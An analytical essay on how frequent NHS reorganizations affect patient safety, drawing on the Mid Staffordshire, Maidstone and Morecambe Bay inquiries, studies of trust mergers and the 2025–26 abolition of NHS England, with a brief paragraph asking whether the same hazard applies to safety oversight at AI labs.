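# Repeated reorganization and change fatigue as a safety hazard: evidence from health systems and AI labs

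## Why the NHS is reorganized so often

A reorganization, or restructuring, is a planned change to an organization's structure, such as merging, splitting, abolishing or moving units, or changing who reports to whom. Most large organizations reorganize occasionally, but the National Health Service (NHS), the tax-funded system that provides most health care in England, does so habitually. Walshe (2010), in *Reorganisation of the NHS in England*, counted at least 15 major structural changes in three decades, about one every two years, and governments have added several since. Researchers and public inquiries have therefore had many chances to see how reorganizing affects staff and patients. Some of them think reorganizing is itself dangerous, whatever the merits of any one new structure.

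### Who delivers, pays and checks

Hospital trusts are public bodies that each run one or more hospitals. Integrated care boards, of which there were 42 in early 2025, plan services for their areas and buy care from the trusts. NHS England sits above the boards. It distributes the money, runs national programmes such as vaccination and screening, plans how many staff the service will need and negotiates medicine prices, according to the King's Fund, a health think tank, in *The reshaping of NHS national bodies has only just started* (2025). Its seven regional offices also monitor how trusts perform. The Department of Health and Social Care, or health department, sets policy, and its minister, the health secretary, answers to Parliament for the whole service.

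Much of the evidence on safety dates from the time of two older bodies, primary care trusts and strategic health authorities. Primary care trusts bought care for their areas until 2013. Strategic health authorities supervised them and many hospital trusts on the department's behalf.

Oversight bodies commission, inspect, regulate or investigate care without delivering it. The boards, the strategic authorities and NHS England all fit that description. The primary care trusts mostly did too, though they also ran some community services. Governments have reorganized oversight bodies far more often than they have hospitals.

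| Year | What the reorganization abolished | What it created |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Hospital boards; local councils' control of services such as vaccination and home nursing | Regional and area health authorities |
| 1982 | Area health authorities | District health authorities |
| 1991 | Health authorities' direct running of hospitals (phased out) | Hospital trusts; budgets for some general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) to buy care |
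| 1996 | Regional and district health authorities | Single-tier health authorities under regional offices |
| 1999 | GPs' own budgets | Primary care groups |
| 2002 | Health authorities, their regional offices and primary care groups | 28 strategic health authorities; primary care trusts across England |
| 2004 | Nothing | Foundation trusts, which are hospital trusts with more freedom from ministers |
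| 2006 | About half the primary care trusts and 18 strategic health authorities, by merger | 152 larger primary care trusts; 10 larger strategic health authorities |
| 2013 | All primary care trusts and strategic health authorities | NHS England; GP-led clinical commissioning groups |
| 2022–23 | Clinical commissioning groups; three national bodies, merged into NHS England | 42 integrated care boards |
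| 2027 (planned) | NHS England | No new body: its functions go to the health department |

Several reorganizations in the table reversed earlier ones. Governments gave GPs budgets in 1991, took them away in 1999, put groups of GPs in charge of buying care in 2013 and abolished those groups in 2022. Some new structures also failed to do what their designers wanted. The 1974 plan was meant to coordinate health and social services by giving health authorities and councils matching boundaries. *Health and Greater Manchester in Historical Perspective* quotes the historian Charles Webster's verdict that the result was "more bureaucratically complex and only marginally more unified".

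### How far the abolition of NHS England has got

On 13 March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish NHS England. The Department of Health and Social Care's impact assessments for the *Health Bill* (2026) give March 2027 as the target for moving NHS England's functions into the department, if Parliament agrees. The law firm Hill Dickinson calculated in *Health Bill released* that the two-year timetable would require the legislation to be in force by April 2027 at the latest.

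The Bill went from the House of Commons to the House of Lords in September 2026. On 24 November the Lords were on their seventh list of committee amendments, according to UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026). The Bill was still not an Act on 26 November, as the Lords had yet to hold the report stage and third reading, and the Commons had yet to consider the Lords' changes. NHS England still exists in law, with about four months to go.

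Managers began the reorganization before the law was passed. *Abolished to perfection?* (Dayan, Reed and colleagues, 2025) reported that by late 2025 a dedicated transition team was at work, the two organizations had made joint senior appointments, and the first steps towards cutting half their combined posts were under way. Ministers have since reversed their plans for two smaller bodies. In October 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care updated its summary of the Bill to show that the national patient-safety investigator would keep its legal status instead of being merged into the care regulator. Six days later, *UK Reverses Health Bill Plan to Abolish England’s Healthwatch Network* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that a patient-feedback network would also survive. The Bill's central measure, the abolition of NHS England, is unchanged.

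### The "redisorganisation" argument

*The “redisorganisation” of the NHS*, an editorial in the British medical journal *BMJ*, popularized a mocking word for reorganizing the NHS yet again and leaving it worse organized. It was about the changes that took effect in 2002. The Labour government took office in 1997 saying that the NHS had suffered too much structural reform. Four years later it began what Smith, Walshe and Hunter (2001) called in the editorial the largest and least debated reorganization in two decades. The government allowed six weeks for consultation and went ahead before publishing the results.

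Smith and colleagues focused less on the new structure than on the burden that the change placed on managers. They wrote that NHS managers largely agreed with the government's goals but needed time to learn the skills to reach them, such as redesigning the path a patient takes through treatment. Instead, managers got a stream of instructions from the centre and another round of restructuring. In one survey cited in their editorial, more than three quarters of managers expected the reorganization to delay the government's own NHS plan. In another, over 80% of GPs thought the plan unachievable in the time allowed. The government had cited no research suggesting that the changes would improve performance.

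Those surveys record what people expected, and managers whose employers were about to disappear had their own reasons to be pessimistic. The remedy Smith and colleagues proposed, handing the NHS to elected regional governments on the Spanish or Swedish model, would also have been a bigger reorganization than the one they were attacking. Still, their complaint resonated with readers. Turner (2002), in a letter printed under the same title, counted six reconfigurations in 15 years as a consultant. Normand, a health economist writing in the same batch of letters, concluded from nine years on a hospital board that management could make radical changes to services only when the basic environment was stable, which would mean that reorganization gets in the way of reform.

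Walshe returned to the subject in July 2010, when a new coalition government proposed to abolish every primary care trust and strategic health authority. Two months earlier, it had promised to stop top-down reorganizations. Walshe's description of the pattern has held up well. The changes are frequent and cyclical, with new ministers reinventing arrangements that their predecessors had abolished. They are also hasty, often starting before Parliament has approved them.

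Walshe drew three lessons from this history. One was that structural change does not work, because the causes of poor performance are seldom shown to be structural. Another was that transition costs are huge and the promised savings rarely arrive. Walshe estimated that the 2010 plan would cost £2–3 billion, using figures from the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, which had found that 51 reorganizations in central government cost £780 million. Walshe does not show the calculation, but the average of about £15 million per reorganization, multiplied by the 162 bodies due for abolition, comes to roughly £2.5 billion. The most important lesson, in Walshe's view, was that reorganization makes services perform worse, because it takes up managers' and clinicians' time, lowers morale and destabilizes organizations that had been coping.

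The evidence for these lessons is uneven. Walshe says that few NHS reorganizations have been properly evaluated. This is much stronger support for saying that nobody has shown they work than for saying that they don't work. The claim about worse performance needs more evidence than an editorial.

Oxman, Sackett and colleagues (2005), a group that included two founders of evidence-based medicine, mocked the lack of evaluation in a spoof research paper, *A surrealistic mega-analysis of redisorganization theories*. Their literature search consisted largely of sitting around and chatting, and the most common reason they found for reorganizing was "no good reason". They coined "accordianization" for endless cycles of centralizing and decentralizing that keep everyone confused, and named the NHS as the best example. They also guessed that a change of leader leads to a reorganization 99% of the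 time. The paper isn't evidence of why the NHS is reorganized, but it does show how frequent reorganization looked to senior people in medicine.

### Why ministers keep doing it

Ministers give plausible reasons for reorganizing the NHS. Karin Smyth, the minister defending the Bill in committee, told MPs in June 2026 that having two centres, NHS England and the department, had led to bureaucracy, duplication and unclear accountability, at significant cost (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 1*, 2026). At a later sitting, she put the expected savings at up to about £1 billion a year by the end of the Parliament (also on TheyWorkForYou).

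The Nuffield Trust, another health think tank, agrees in *What's in the Bill?* (2026) that there was unhelpful duplication and sees real opportunities in removing it. The King's Fund, however, doubted in 2025 that there was enough duplication to justify halving the workforce. It also compared the £175 million saving reported at the time with the deficit of almost £7 billion that hospital trusts expected. Wes Streeting, the health secretary who announced the abolition, had argued against it about six weeks earlier, saying he could spend a great deal of Parliament's time and taxpayers' money on it and "not make a single difference to the patient interest".

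That remark comes from Timmins, in *Keir Starmer's decision to abolish NHS England is a high-risk strategy* (2025), which also gives the best account of why the same reasons keep coming back. Andrew Lansley, health secretary from 2010, wanted an independent board to run the NHS so that politicians would stop micromanaging it. That board became NHS England. Under its chief executive Simon Stevens, it took over much of the policy making as well as the running of services. Frustrated ministers took new powers of direction over it in 2022, and the department hired more and more civil servants to monitor it. This created two overlapping sets of teams, the duplication that the 2026 Bill is meant to end. A reform intended to reduce political control had led to complaints that there was too little of it. The King's Fund, in *Explaining the Health Bill (NHS Modernisation Bill 2026)* (2026), already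 warns of over-centralization and an interventionist health secretary.

*Foundation Hospitals* (Walshe, 2003) reported that advocates of foundation trusts promised to free hospitals from central government, while critics saw a "reheated version" of the existing hospital trusts. The 2026 Bill would also reverse some of this independence by letting the health secretary appoint foundation trusts' boards and cap their day-to-day spending.

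The NHS runs on taxes, so it needs a minister who answers for it, but it is also so large that it needs managers whom ministers leave alone. I doubt that any structure could settle the conflict between these needs. Every structure gives up some ministerial accountability for more managerial independence, or the reverse, so every incoming minister finds a real defect to fix.

Poor results do not seem to be the trigger for reorganizations. Ministers announced major ones in both 2010 and 2025. Public satisfaction with the NHS was at a record high in 2010, according to a *BMJ* editorial reposted by the campaign group Doctors for the NHS, and at a record low in 2025, according to Dayan and colleagues.

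The politician who starts a reorganization is also often gone before it takes effect. Keith Joseph's 1974 structure came into force under Barbara Castle, who had been in office for only weeks and had doubts about it. Her chief official told her that she could still stop it, but *McKinsey and the ‘Tripartite Monster’* recounts that she saw no alternative to continuing, since stopping would probably have caused chaos. *The British NHS at 75* notes that Lansley lost the health post in autumn 2012, months before NHS England took over. James Murray had replaced Streeting by the time of the Bill's first full Commons debate in June 2026. By September, Andy Burnham was prime minister, Yvette Cooper was health secretary, and the Institute for Government had published *Will Yvette Cooper and Andy Burnham still abolish NHS England?* (2026). So far they have continued with the abolition. Reorganizations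 are easy to start, stopping one halfway looks worse than finishing it, and hardly anyone later measures what it achieved.

### The hazard claim

Almost nobody disputes that reorganizations are disruptive. The Nuffield Trust calls disruption inevitable, with officials "busy reorganising themselves instead of improving services". If this were the only harm, it would be a one-off disruption to weigh against the benefits.

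The hazard claim is that repeated reorganization can do lasting damage. After a single reorganization, people settle into their new posts, the new bodies learn their work and performance recovers. If the next reorganization comes before that recovery is complete, the losses accumulate and the organization may never fully recover. This lasting damage is called repetitive change injury. One possible cause is change fatigue, the perception that too much is changing and the exhaustion that accompanies it. The NHS undergoes a major change about every two years, so the risk depends largely on whether recovery takes longer than that. Patient safety is at stake because the reorganizations mainly affect the bodies that are supposed to notice when a hospital is failing, as they were slow to do at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust in the 2000s.

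There are two good reasons to doubt that reorganization harms care. First, care may not depend much on the layers of management above it. In *From Our Correspondents* (1986), a contributor from Frenchay, near Bristol, already called administrative changes every few years the norm, but thought that British patients still had one of the best services in the world because of the dedication of the staff closest to them. Second, governments may reorganize services that are already in trouble, so bad results afterwards could come from the earlier problems.

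AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, also reorganize, and some of their staff do work much like an oversight body's, testing models for dangers and investigating what goes wrong. Whether the hazard exists there depends on three things. The first is whether, after a reshuffle, each known risk still has an owner and staff know whom to tell about a new one. The second is whether safety reviews, the checks a lab must finish before steps such as releasing a model, stall while teams move. The third is whether the remaining oversight staff keep looking for problems and speaking up about them, or lose heart.

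## How responsibility and knowledge are lost in a reorganization

Suppose a regional health office knows that one of its hospitals is short of nurses, and a manager at the office has promised to check again in the spring. Over the winter the government abolishes the office and divides its duties among several successors. The new rules describe these duties in broad terms such as "performance management", which each successor can read as somebody else's job. The manager takes redundancy, and the files go to a colleague who has never visited the hospital. The files don't mention the promise to check again. When the successors start work, nobody tells them of any problem at the hospital, so they assume it is fine.

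By then nobody clearly has the duty to check the hospital, and nobody remembers why it needed checking. People could probably repair either loss alone. A body that knew it was responsible could rediscover the shortage, and a manager who remembered the shortage could press whoever had taken over. When its manager left, the office lost corporate memory, meaning what an organization knows through its people, records and contacts, including which problems are still unresolved. Knowledge of unresolved problems is the easiest to lose, because files record what happened more reliably than what somebody was still worried about.

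### Mid Staffordshire's changing supervisors

The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), usually called the Francis inquiry after its chairman, Robert Francis, found that care at the trust's hospital in Stafford, in the English Midlands, was appalling between 2005 and 2008. A primary care trust bought the hospital's services, a strategic health authority supervised it and several regulators had assessed it, but for years none of them did anything effective. The truth came out partly through the hospital's death rates, but mainly because a determined group of patients and relatives kept complaining.

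Ministers planned a reorganization in 2001 and carried it out in 2002, leaving England with 28 strategic health authorities and 303 primary care trusts. Shropshire and Staffordshire, the new strategic authority that supervised Stafford, had about 47 staff for 18 organizations. The Francis inquiry contrasted the small strategic authorities with the old regional health authorities, which had each employed some 2,000 people. Shropshire and Staffordshire's chairman, Mike Brereton, said it had managed with the staff it had.

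The authority knew that inspectors had found problems at Stafford in 2002, and that the trust had won a three-star national rating in 2003 and lost it a year later. But Brereton thought that other trusts in the area had far worse problems, and the authority's monitoring gave him little reason to think otherwise. Its performance team checked the trusts' own figures against national targets, and visited only to meet managers. The health department also kept changing the targets. Of the 14 indicators that the authority tracked in 2004–05 and 2005–06, only waiting times in accident and emergency (A&E) appeared in both years. Few of the 14 had much to do with whether treatment was safe.

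### The 2006 handover

In July and August 2006 the government merged the authority with two of its neighbours to form the West Midlands Strategic Health Authority. Across England, 10 strategic authorities and 152 primary care trusts remained. In the West Midlands, 30 primary care trusts became 17.

The new authority was responsible for 57 organizations serving 5.4 million people. It had to cut its predecessors' combined staff by 60%, to 75, and it inherited a deficit of £37 million. Redundancies were still going on in 2007. David Nicholson, who ran all three old authorities during the merger and later became chief executive of the whole NHS, told the inquiry that most of the people doing the work had no certainty about their own future. The three authorities had also supervised hospitals differently. Nicholson's own, in Birmingham and the Black Country, had stepped in readily when hospitals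 had problems, while the one covering Stafford had seen its role more as helping them.

A transition team set up the new authority's systems but paid little attention to what the old authorities knew. Cynthia Bower, the new chief executive, knew of no formal handover meetings. She relied on people to come forward if they were worried about a particular trust. Several raised concerns about other trusts, but nobody mentioned Stafford.

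The clinical handover was especially thin. Rashmi Shukla became both medical director, a new post, and director of public health, a post whose previous holder had already left. Nobody from the old Shropshire and Staffordshire authority gave her a formal briefing. She received two short documents from Paulette Myers, who had led that authority's work on clinical standards, and one appears to have been an unfinished draft. In the fuller one, Myers wrote that she was the only member of her team left and was struggling to chase hospitals for their reports on serious incidents. The documents contained almost nothing about individual hospitals. Myers was certain she had left other papers. Francis replied that if papers had gone missing, this further confirmed that corporate memory had been poorly transferred.

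Finance staff produced a limited written handover, but performance staff produced none. Philip Taylor, the old authority's director of performance and finance, explained that the performance staff had moved to the new authority and would have taken their records with them. This is a fair defence for those staff, since people who transfer bring more knowledge than a document could hold, but it doesn't apply to the clinical team, most of whom had left.

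Responsibility became unclear at the same time. Ministers wanted the primary care trusts to take over most of the work of supervising hospitals, while the strategic authorities supervised the primary care trusts. The Francis inquiry found that the strategic authorities gave up their more active role before the new primary care trusts were ready to take it on, and that leaders at the two levels had different ideas of who was doing what. The primary care trusts had few tools for monitoring quality. The West Midlands authority was developing safety measures for them to use, but this took longer than expected, and the authority did too little to cover the gap in the meantime.

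Years later, witnesses still disagreed about whose job it had been to oversee hospitals. A 2002 government document had given strategic authorities the main role in managing trusts' performance, but Nicholson told the inquiry that nobody had intended them to do this for hospitals or given them the capacity for it. Bower was "absolutely clear" that safe staffing was the hospital's responsibility, not the authority's. Francis concluded that the authority was still responsible for any concern that came to its attention, because it had never explicitly given up its oversight of hospitals and was willing to intervene forcibly when it saw a need.

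Some concerns about Stafford reached the authority. In 2006 a team of clinicians reviewed the trust's services for children and made damning criticisms, some of which were similar to those in a 2002 inspection. Nobody had settled who should act on such reviews, and the authority's board never learned of this one. Nobody at the authority seems to have read the trust's report on a serious incident involving a patient, Gillian Astbury, or grasped its significance. The authority was receiving thousands of incident reports from around the region and had few people to read them.

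The government knew that reorganizing carried a risk. Nicholson said that performance often dips during reorganizations and that officials had tried to limit the effect. He did not think the risk had played a big part in the decision to go ahead. The inquiry found no sign that anyone had assessed the risk to patients beforehand.

### Causing harm and failing to detect it

In his letter to the health secretary, Francis blamed the poor treatment of patients in Stafford primarily on the trust's own board, which did not listen to patients and staff and tolerated poor standards. He then listed eight reasons why the wider system had failed to notice. One was the assumption that monitoring or intervening was someone else's responsibility. The last was that, until recently, people had not appreciated how "repeated, multi-level reorganisation" could make organizations lose their focus and corporate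 memory. The 2006 changes disrupted two levels at about the same time, the bodies that bought care and the bodies that supervised it, so neither was well placed to fill the gaps in the other's memory.

If the government had not reorganized the health authorities in 2006, the same board would still have run the hospital in the same way. A stable authority could at most have noticed the problems sooner, which would have spared some of the later patients.

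Two of Francis's findings cast doubt even on that. He thought the best possible handover would probably not have passed on a clear concern about Stafford, because the old authority does not seem to have had one. He also concluded that the new authority ultimately missed the problem because of a culture that trusted hospital boards too readily and gave more weight to good news than to bad, rather than because of gaps in the system or a lack of resources. For example, when figures published in 2007 showed a high death rate at the trust, the authority focused on questioning the statistics and did not check whether patients were at risk.

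These findings limit what we can conclude about reorganization from Mid Staffordshire, but I don't think they rule it out as evidence. The finding about handovers concerns worries that people already had. Shukla suggested, with hindsight, that a handover should include a risk assessment of every organization, even those nobody is worried about. Anyone who did this for Stafford in 2006 would have had to consider the lost star rating, the 2002 inspection and the new criticism of children's services together. A merger is a natural time for such a review, but nobody did one during this merger.

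Structural change may also have contributed to the bad care itself. Francis wrote that the board had let care suffer partly because it was concentrating on waiting-time targets, a balanced budget and winning foundation trust status. Foundation status was itself a reorganization because it took a hospital out of the NHS chain of command and put it under a separate regulator. Preparing for a new structure was therefore one of the things that distracted the board from its patients. Otherwise, reorganization is relevant to why the bad care went unnoticed.

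After the scandal, the West Midlands authority began to take a more active and questioning approach to hospitals. The 2013 reorganization abolished the authority, and Francis noted that this cut the work short.

### Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells

The Mid Staffordshire reorganizations mostly took place above the hospital. The Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells trust, in Kent, was also repeatedly reorganized inside its hospitals. Between October 2005 and September 2006, more than 500 of the trust's patients developed an infection with *Clostridium difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, mostly in older people who have recently taken antibiotics. The Healthcare Commission, then the national inspectorate, estimated in its *Investigation into outbreaks of Clostridium difficile at Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells* (2007) that the infection was definitely or probably the main cause of about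 60 deaths in that period, but cautioned that some of these patients would have died even with the best care. The trust had two outbreaks and failed to recognize the first, which affected 150 people.

The trust had changed its committees considerably over the previous three or four years. At first, the infection control committee reported to a group that the infection control doctor attended. From March 2004 it reported to a different group, and the doctor was not a member. The director in charge of infection control went to only three of that group's meetings between 2004 and 2006, and nobody went in his place. The infection specialists still had a formal route to the board, but the people who understood infection were mostly absent from a crucial stage of it. Another group, which examined incident reports for risks to patients, ceased to exist after January 2006, between the two outbreaks.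 The investigators could not establish who had taken over its work.

Senior managers changed often too. Five people served as director or acting director of finance in four years, and the role of operations director changed at least six times. Some clinical staff had worked under four or five managers in as many years. Many senior staff told the investigators that so much change made it unclear who was accountable for what.

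Responsibility was also unclear outside the trust. When the government set up the Health Protection Agency, a national body for controlling infectious disease, its local units took over the money and staff that primary care trusts had used for infection control. The primary care trusts in Kent then signed an agreement that the local unit would monitor outbreaks, and considered their own duty done. But the unit thought its job was to support hospitals, not police them. It did not monitor their *C. difficile* figures, which went to a regional office. When the unit heard in December 2005 that two wards at Maidstone had six cases each, it accepted the trust's assurance that everything was under control. This is a clearer example than Stafford of a duty lost in a transfer, because the two sides understood the transfer differently even though they had put it in writing.

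The Healthcare Commission concluded that constant structural changes and the turnover of managers had prevented people from settling into their roles and focusing on the key issues. But it gave at least as much weight to other causes. The trust had no effective system for tracking the infection. More than 90% of the beds on its medical wards were full, nurses were too rushed to clean equipment properly, and managers were preoccupied with money and the A&E target. Crowding and understaffing explain the spread of the infection much better than committee changes do.

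Even the failure to notice the first outbreak had explanations other than reorganization. The trust attributed it mainly to the absence of its leading infection control nurse, who fell ill in the summer of 2005 and retired that October. A single retirement can damage corporate memory as much as a restructuring if nobody covers the post. Inspectors had also given the trust the lowest rating for managing risk in December 2002, before most of the committee changes. The commission noted that another hospital trust with serious *C. difficile* outbreaks, at Stoke Mandeville, had also been through a difficult merger, and thought the similarities were unlikely to be a coincidence. However, it investigated both trusts because they had outbreaks, and did not look at how many trusts had merged without having one.

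One concern at Maidstone did survive a reorganization. In June 2006 the health protection unit wrote to the chief executive about the trust's handling of the second outbreak. It also made its own count of the deaths, and in July the Kent and Medway Strategic Health Authority used that count as the basis for asking the Healthcare Commission to investigate. The authority merged into a larger one that summer, and the investigation began in October. Unlike at Stafford, where nobody in the old authority had formed a clear concern to pass on, officials in Kent had put theirs in writing and sent it to an outside body before it could be lost in the merger.

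### Morecambe Bay

Kirkup (2015), in *The Report of the Morecambe Bay Investigation*, gives little weight to reorganization. The investigation examined the maternity unit at Furness General Hospital in north-west England and found 20 cases of significant or major failures of care, associated with the deaths of three mothers and 16 babies. Better care would have been expected to save one of the mothers and 11 of the babies.

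Kirkup traced the harm to the unit itself. Some staff lacked basic clinical skills, and midwives, obstetricians and paediatricians worked together very badly. A few dominant midwives pursued natural childbirth even when it was unsafe, and the unit's investigations of incidents were superficial and protected staff. The first sign of trouble came in 2004, when a baby died after a mismanaged labour. All of these problems could have started and continued without a reorganization.

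In 2009, responsibility for checking how the trust had dealt with serious incidents passed from the regional strategic health authority to the primary care trusts. Kirkup's report discusses this transfer when it examines why outsiders took so long to act. It presents the transfer mainly as a missed opportunity, because somebody could have used it to look at all the maternity incidents together. Five had occurred in 2008 alone, and the strategic authority had not known about all of them, apparently because the hospital had reported some only to the primary care trusts.

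A more damaging handover occurred at the Care Quality Commission, which had replaced the Healthcare Commission as the inspectorate in 2009. Its regional director, Alan Jefferson, was worried about the maternity unit and wrote in December 2009 that teamwork there was poor. He retired soon afterwards. His successor, Sue McMillan, concluded from his briefing that the trust was dealing with its problems, and she thought the main one was a shortage of staff. In April 2010 the commission registered the trust without conditions. Kirkup criticized the lack of continuity between the two directors.

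Unlike Shukla in the West Midlands, McMillan received a briefing, but it included a false reassurance that the five incidents of 2008 were unconnected. Several organizations believed this, and none had checked it properly. An outside review had called the incidents apparently coincidental, even though the trust had instructed the reviewer not to investigate them.

The clearest example of two bodies relying on each other involved no transfer of duties. The health service ombudsman, who investigates patients' complaints, declined to investigate one baby's death partly because she thought the Care Quality Commission was better placed to deal with the failings behind it. Within months, officials at the commission were treating her decision as evidence that the trust had fixed those failings or was fixing them. The commission was new and, in Kirkup's account, chaotic, which probably contributed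 to the misunderstanding, but the same thing could easily happen between two bodies that had not been reorganized.

After the report came out, Kirkup told HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, that government reorganizations were "a contributory factor" in failures of care and that the NHS had been through too many of them in too short a time. He argued that reorganizations add work for people who already have to keep services safe, and that several at once do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. His example was the drive to turn every hospital trust into a foundation trust while the government was also overhauling quality regulation. His argument had little to do with lost records or unclear duties. It is the opinion of an experienced investigator, and it goes beyond what his investigation found about Furness General.

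## How reorganization delays other work

The extra work that Kirkup described falls first on managers. When two health bodies merge, their managers have to design a new structure, consult staff, apply for their own posts and interview candidates for the posts below their own. Then they have to combine the two bodies' budgets, computer systems and clinical policies. Much of this takes time they would otherwise have spent running or improving services.

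Decisions also have to wait for appointments. A merged trust needs a board before it can choose directors, and directors before it can choose the middle managers who run individual services. A manager who may not have a job in three months has little authority or reason to start a new clinic. HSJ's *Vacancies at the top force merger delays* reported that some trusts had put off merging for six months or more because they had not appointed chairs in time. Many of the new trusts that opened that April still had no chief executive.

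Routine care continues during a merger because patients keep arriving, but work without a fixed deadline gets delayed, such as redesigning a service or getting two hospitals to follow the same procedures.

### Nine mergers in London

There were 99 mergers of NHS trusts between 1997 and 2001. Naomi Fulop and colleagues, at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, studied the nine trusts formed by mergers in the London area in 1998 and 1999. They published their main results in the *BMJ* in 2002 and a longer account, *All pain and no gain* (Protopsaltis, Fulop and colleagues), in 2003.

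To find out why the trusts had merged, the researchers read the public consultation documents and interviewed 14 people at seven health authorities. They then studied four of the mergers in depth: one of general hospitals, one of mental health services and two of community services. They interviewed 96 people about these four mergers two years afterward, split almost evenly between senior managers, the managers and professionals who ran services, and outsiders such as patients' representatives. They also compared management costs at merged trusts with those at London trusts that had not merged, using regression, a statistical method that can adjust for other differences.

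The mergers set back service development by at least 18 months. Interviewees in all four trusts said senior managers had at some point lost control of both long-term plans and daily operations. The researchers traced the delays mainly to late appointments of middle managers, along with money shortages and computer problems. At the general hospitals, planned changes to A&E, maternity and pathology had still not happened, and the departments on the two sites worked largely separately. One community trust had fallen behind with intermediate care, which helps people recover after hospital or avoid going in. Its outlying services had gone months without enough managers to take part in planning.

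The mental health trust's local services suffered least. The trust had handed control of them to borough managers before the merger, so those managers were already in place when the top of the organization changed. This is only one case, but it fits the idea that vacant posts cause much of the delay.

The mergers also saved less than their planners had promised. Cutting the number of management boards was supposed to save each merged trust £500,000 to £750,000 a year. The trusts' finance managers believed that it had, but the average saving was about £179,000 in the first year and £347,000 in the second, roughly a third and two thirds of the lower target. The trusts had underestimated the cost of merging, and often paid outside consultants to help. According to the consultation documents, the savings would be spent on services, but Hutchings, Allen and colleagues (2003), in *The Process and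 Impact of Trust Mergers in the National Health Service*, the study's financial paper, found it unclear how the trusts had reinvested them.

The mergers had some benefits. Small specialist services, such as those for drug users and for children's mental health, joined up and had more influence. Managers in one community trust felt the merger had freed them from a stagnant, old-fashioned culture. By the second year, interviewees were starting to see improvements in services.

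### How far to trust the 18 months

The cost figures come from a comparison with unmerged trusts, but the 18-month delay comes from interviews in four merged trusts, where people estimated how far behind their plans they were. Trusts that stayed separate probably fell behind their plans too, but nobody interviewed their staff to find out by how much. If the original plans were too optimistic, as Protopsaltis and colleagues say merger plans tend to be, some of the 18 months reflects unrealistic plans rather than time lost to the merger.

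Many of the trusts were also struggling before they merged. Health authority representatives admitted privately that some mergers were a way to impose new managers on trusts they thought were badly run, and several trusts had deficits. A struggling trust might have taken just as long to improve its services without a merger. The researchers picked the four trusts to cover different services and parts of London, so they are not a random sample of NHS mergers, let alone of reorganizations that abolish or merge oversight bodies.

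Even so, the interviewees did not all have the same reasons to complain. Senior managers tended to stress the benefits, while service managers and outsiders were more critical. Yet people inside and outside the trusts described the same loss of control. The interviews are good evidence that mergers delayed work and reasonable evidence of how, but the figure of 18 months is much less certain.

*Changing organisations*, by Fulop, Protopsaltis and colleagues, reports that the problems had persisted when the team returned in the third year. Staff who felt that the other trust had taken theirs over were less willing to adopt its good practice. Fulop told HSJ in August 2002 that managers were regaining some control, but that their earlier loss of it was still delaying work, in some cases by two and a half years. Savings were still growing in the second year and may have reached the target later,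 but the project ended before third-year figures were available.

The Commission for Health Improvement, the national inspectorate before the Healthcare Commission, had seen similar problems on its visits. Its communications director, Matt Tee, told HSJ in February 2002 that mergers took up the time of clinical managers as well as administrators, and that merging trusts quite commonly "take their eye off the ball of clinical quality". Clinical managers are often the people who would investigate an incident or notice that a ward is in trouble, so distracting them threatens safety more directly than delaying a computer system does.

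In the same article, Nigel Edwards of the NHS Confederation, which represents health organizations, said that research in business and the NHS put the time lost at 18 months to two years. He also said that some of the poorly rated merged hospitals had merged because they had been "deeply dysfunctional for a long time". Their low ratings are therefore weak evidence that merging caused their problems, though they do suggest that merging did not fix them.

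### Integrated care boards since 2025

When ministers announced the abolition of NHS England in March 2025, they also told the 42 integrated care boards, which plan and buy local care, to halve their running costs. Hoddinott (2026) writes in *One year on*, an article for the Institute for Government, that the aim is to reduce the number of boards to 26 and halve their staff.

Neither figure is quite current. The National Audit Office counted 25 boards or clusters of boards in September 2026. NHS England's *Integrated care in your area* explains that boards in a cluster share leaders and teams but keep separate budgets and legal duties. There are still 36 boards in law, according to NHS England's *Integrated care boards in England*, because an order in April 2026 abolished 12 and created six. The National Audit Office reported in November that the boards were now cutting running costs by 43%,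 and that NHS England expected them to lose about a third of their staff, or 8,000 posts, as a result.

The boards started redesigning themselves long before they had the money for redundancies. Some had agreed new structures and begun talking to staff within months of the announcement, then had to stop because nobody had settled who would pay. One chief executive told her board that redundancies would cost £1 billion nationally, according to The MJ's *ICBs pause or postpone redundancy programmes due to lack of funding*. The UK government gave the go-ahead in November 2025. By then the boards had spent eight months preparing for cuts, but they still employed 24,758 people, only 22 fewer than in July 2024, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Integrated care boards* (2026).

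The government delayed the restructuring further in December, when it decided that boards would keep some functions it had earlier marked for transfer. Sarah Walter of the NHS Alliance, which represents health organizations, told MPs in May 2026 that navigating the changes had taken up a huge amount of management capacity, according to the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Leaders of GP and other community services had already complained that the restructuring was slowing plans for more joined-up care outside hospital, as Patient Safety Learning (2025) noted. Hoddinott thought it was also limiting the analysis needed for new budgets based on the health of local populations. He wrote that most staff at the boards, NHS England and the department were now fighting for their jobs or redesigning their organizations.

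### The special-needs teams

Boards help arrange health care, such as speech therapy, for children with special educational needs and disabilities. In May 2025 the government listed this work as under review for transfer to other bodies. Some boards responded by making the staff redundant. Hoddinott told the committee he had heard of boards cutting the whole function, while the department expected boards to continue the work and thought NHS England was responsible for making sure they did.

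Nobody had decided that this work should stop. The boards acted on a provisional list, and the department relied on NHS England to protect work that some boards no longer had the staff to do. Hoddinott did not say how many boards had lost these staff or what happened to the children. Months later, HSJ reported that ministers had given boards part of the responsibility for a new £1.8 billion special-needs programme. Health leaders said this was in "real tension" with the staff cuts. Boards that had lost their teams would presumably have to hire new ones before they could contribute much to the programme.

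### Hospital building

The abolition of NHS England has also hampered a programme to build new hospitals, which the department and NHS England run together (Dunton, 2026, *NHS England abolition ‘is hampering £60bn New Hospital Programme’*). The National Audit Office found that senior staff who understood the programme resigned after the abolition was announced, that a recruitment freeze made them hard to replace, and that changes in responsibilities slowed funding approvals and contracts. In November 2025, 138 of the programme's 357 posts were vacant. The department rated the risk of delay from vacancies as "red", but said it could do little to reduce that risk until it had settled its own future structure.

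The programme was years behind schedule before the announcement. Its vacancy rate was already 31% in 2023, compared with 39% in 2025, so reorganization can explain only part of the staff shortage. Further delay would still matter for safety because seven of the hospitals awaiting replacement contain a lightweight concrete that is prone to crumbling.

### What had improved by late 2026

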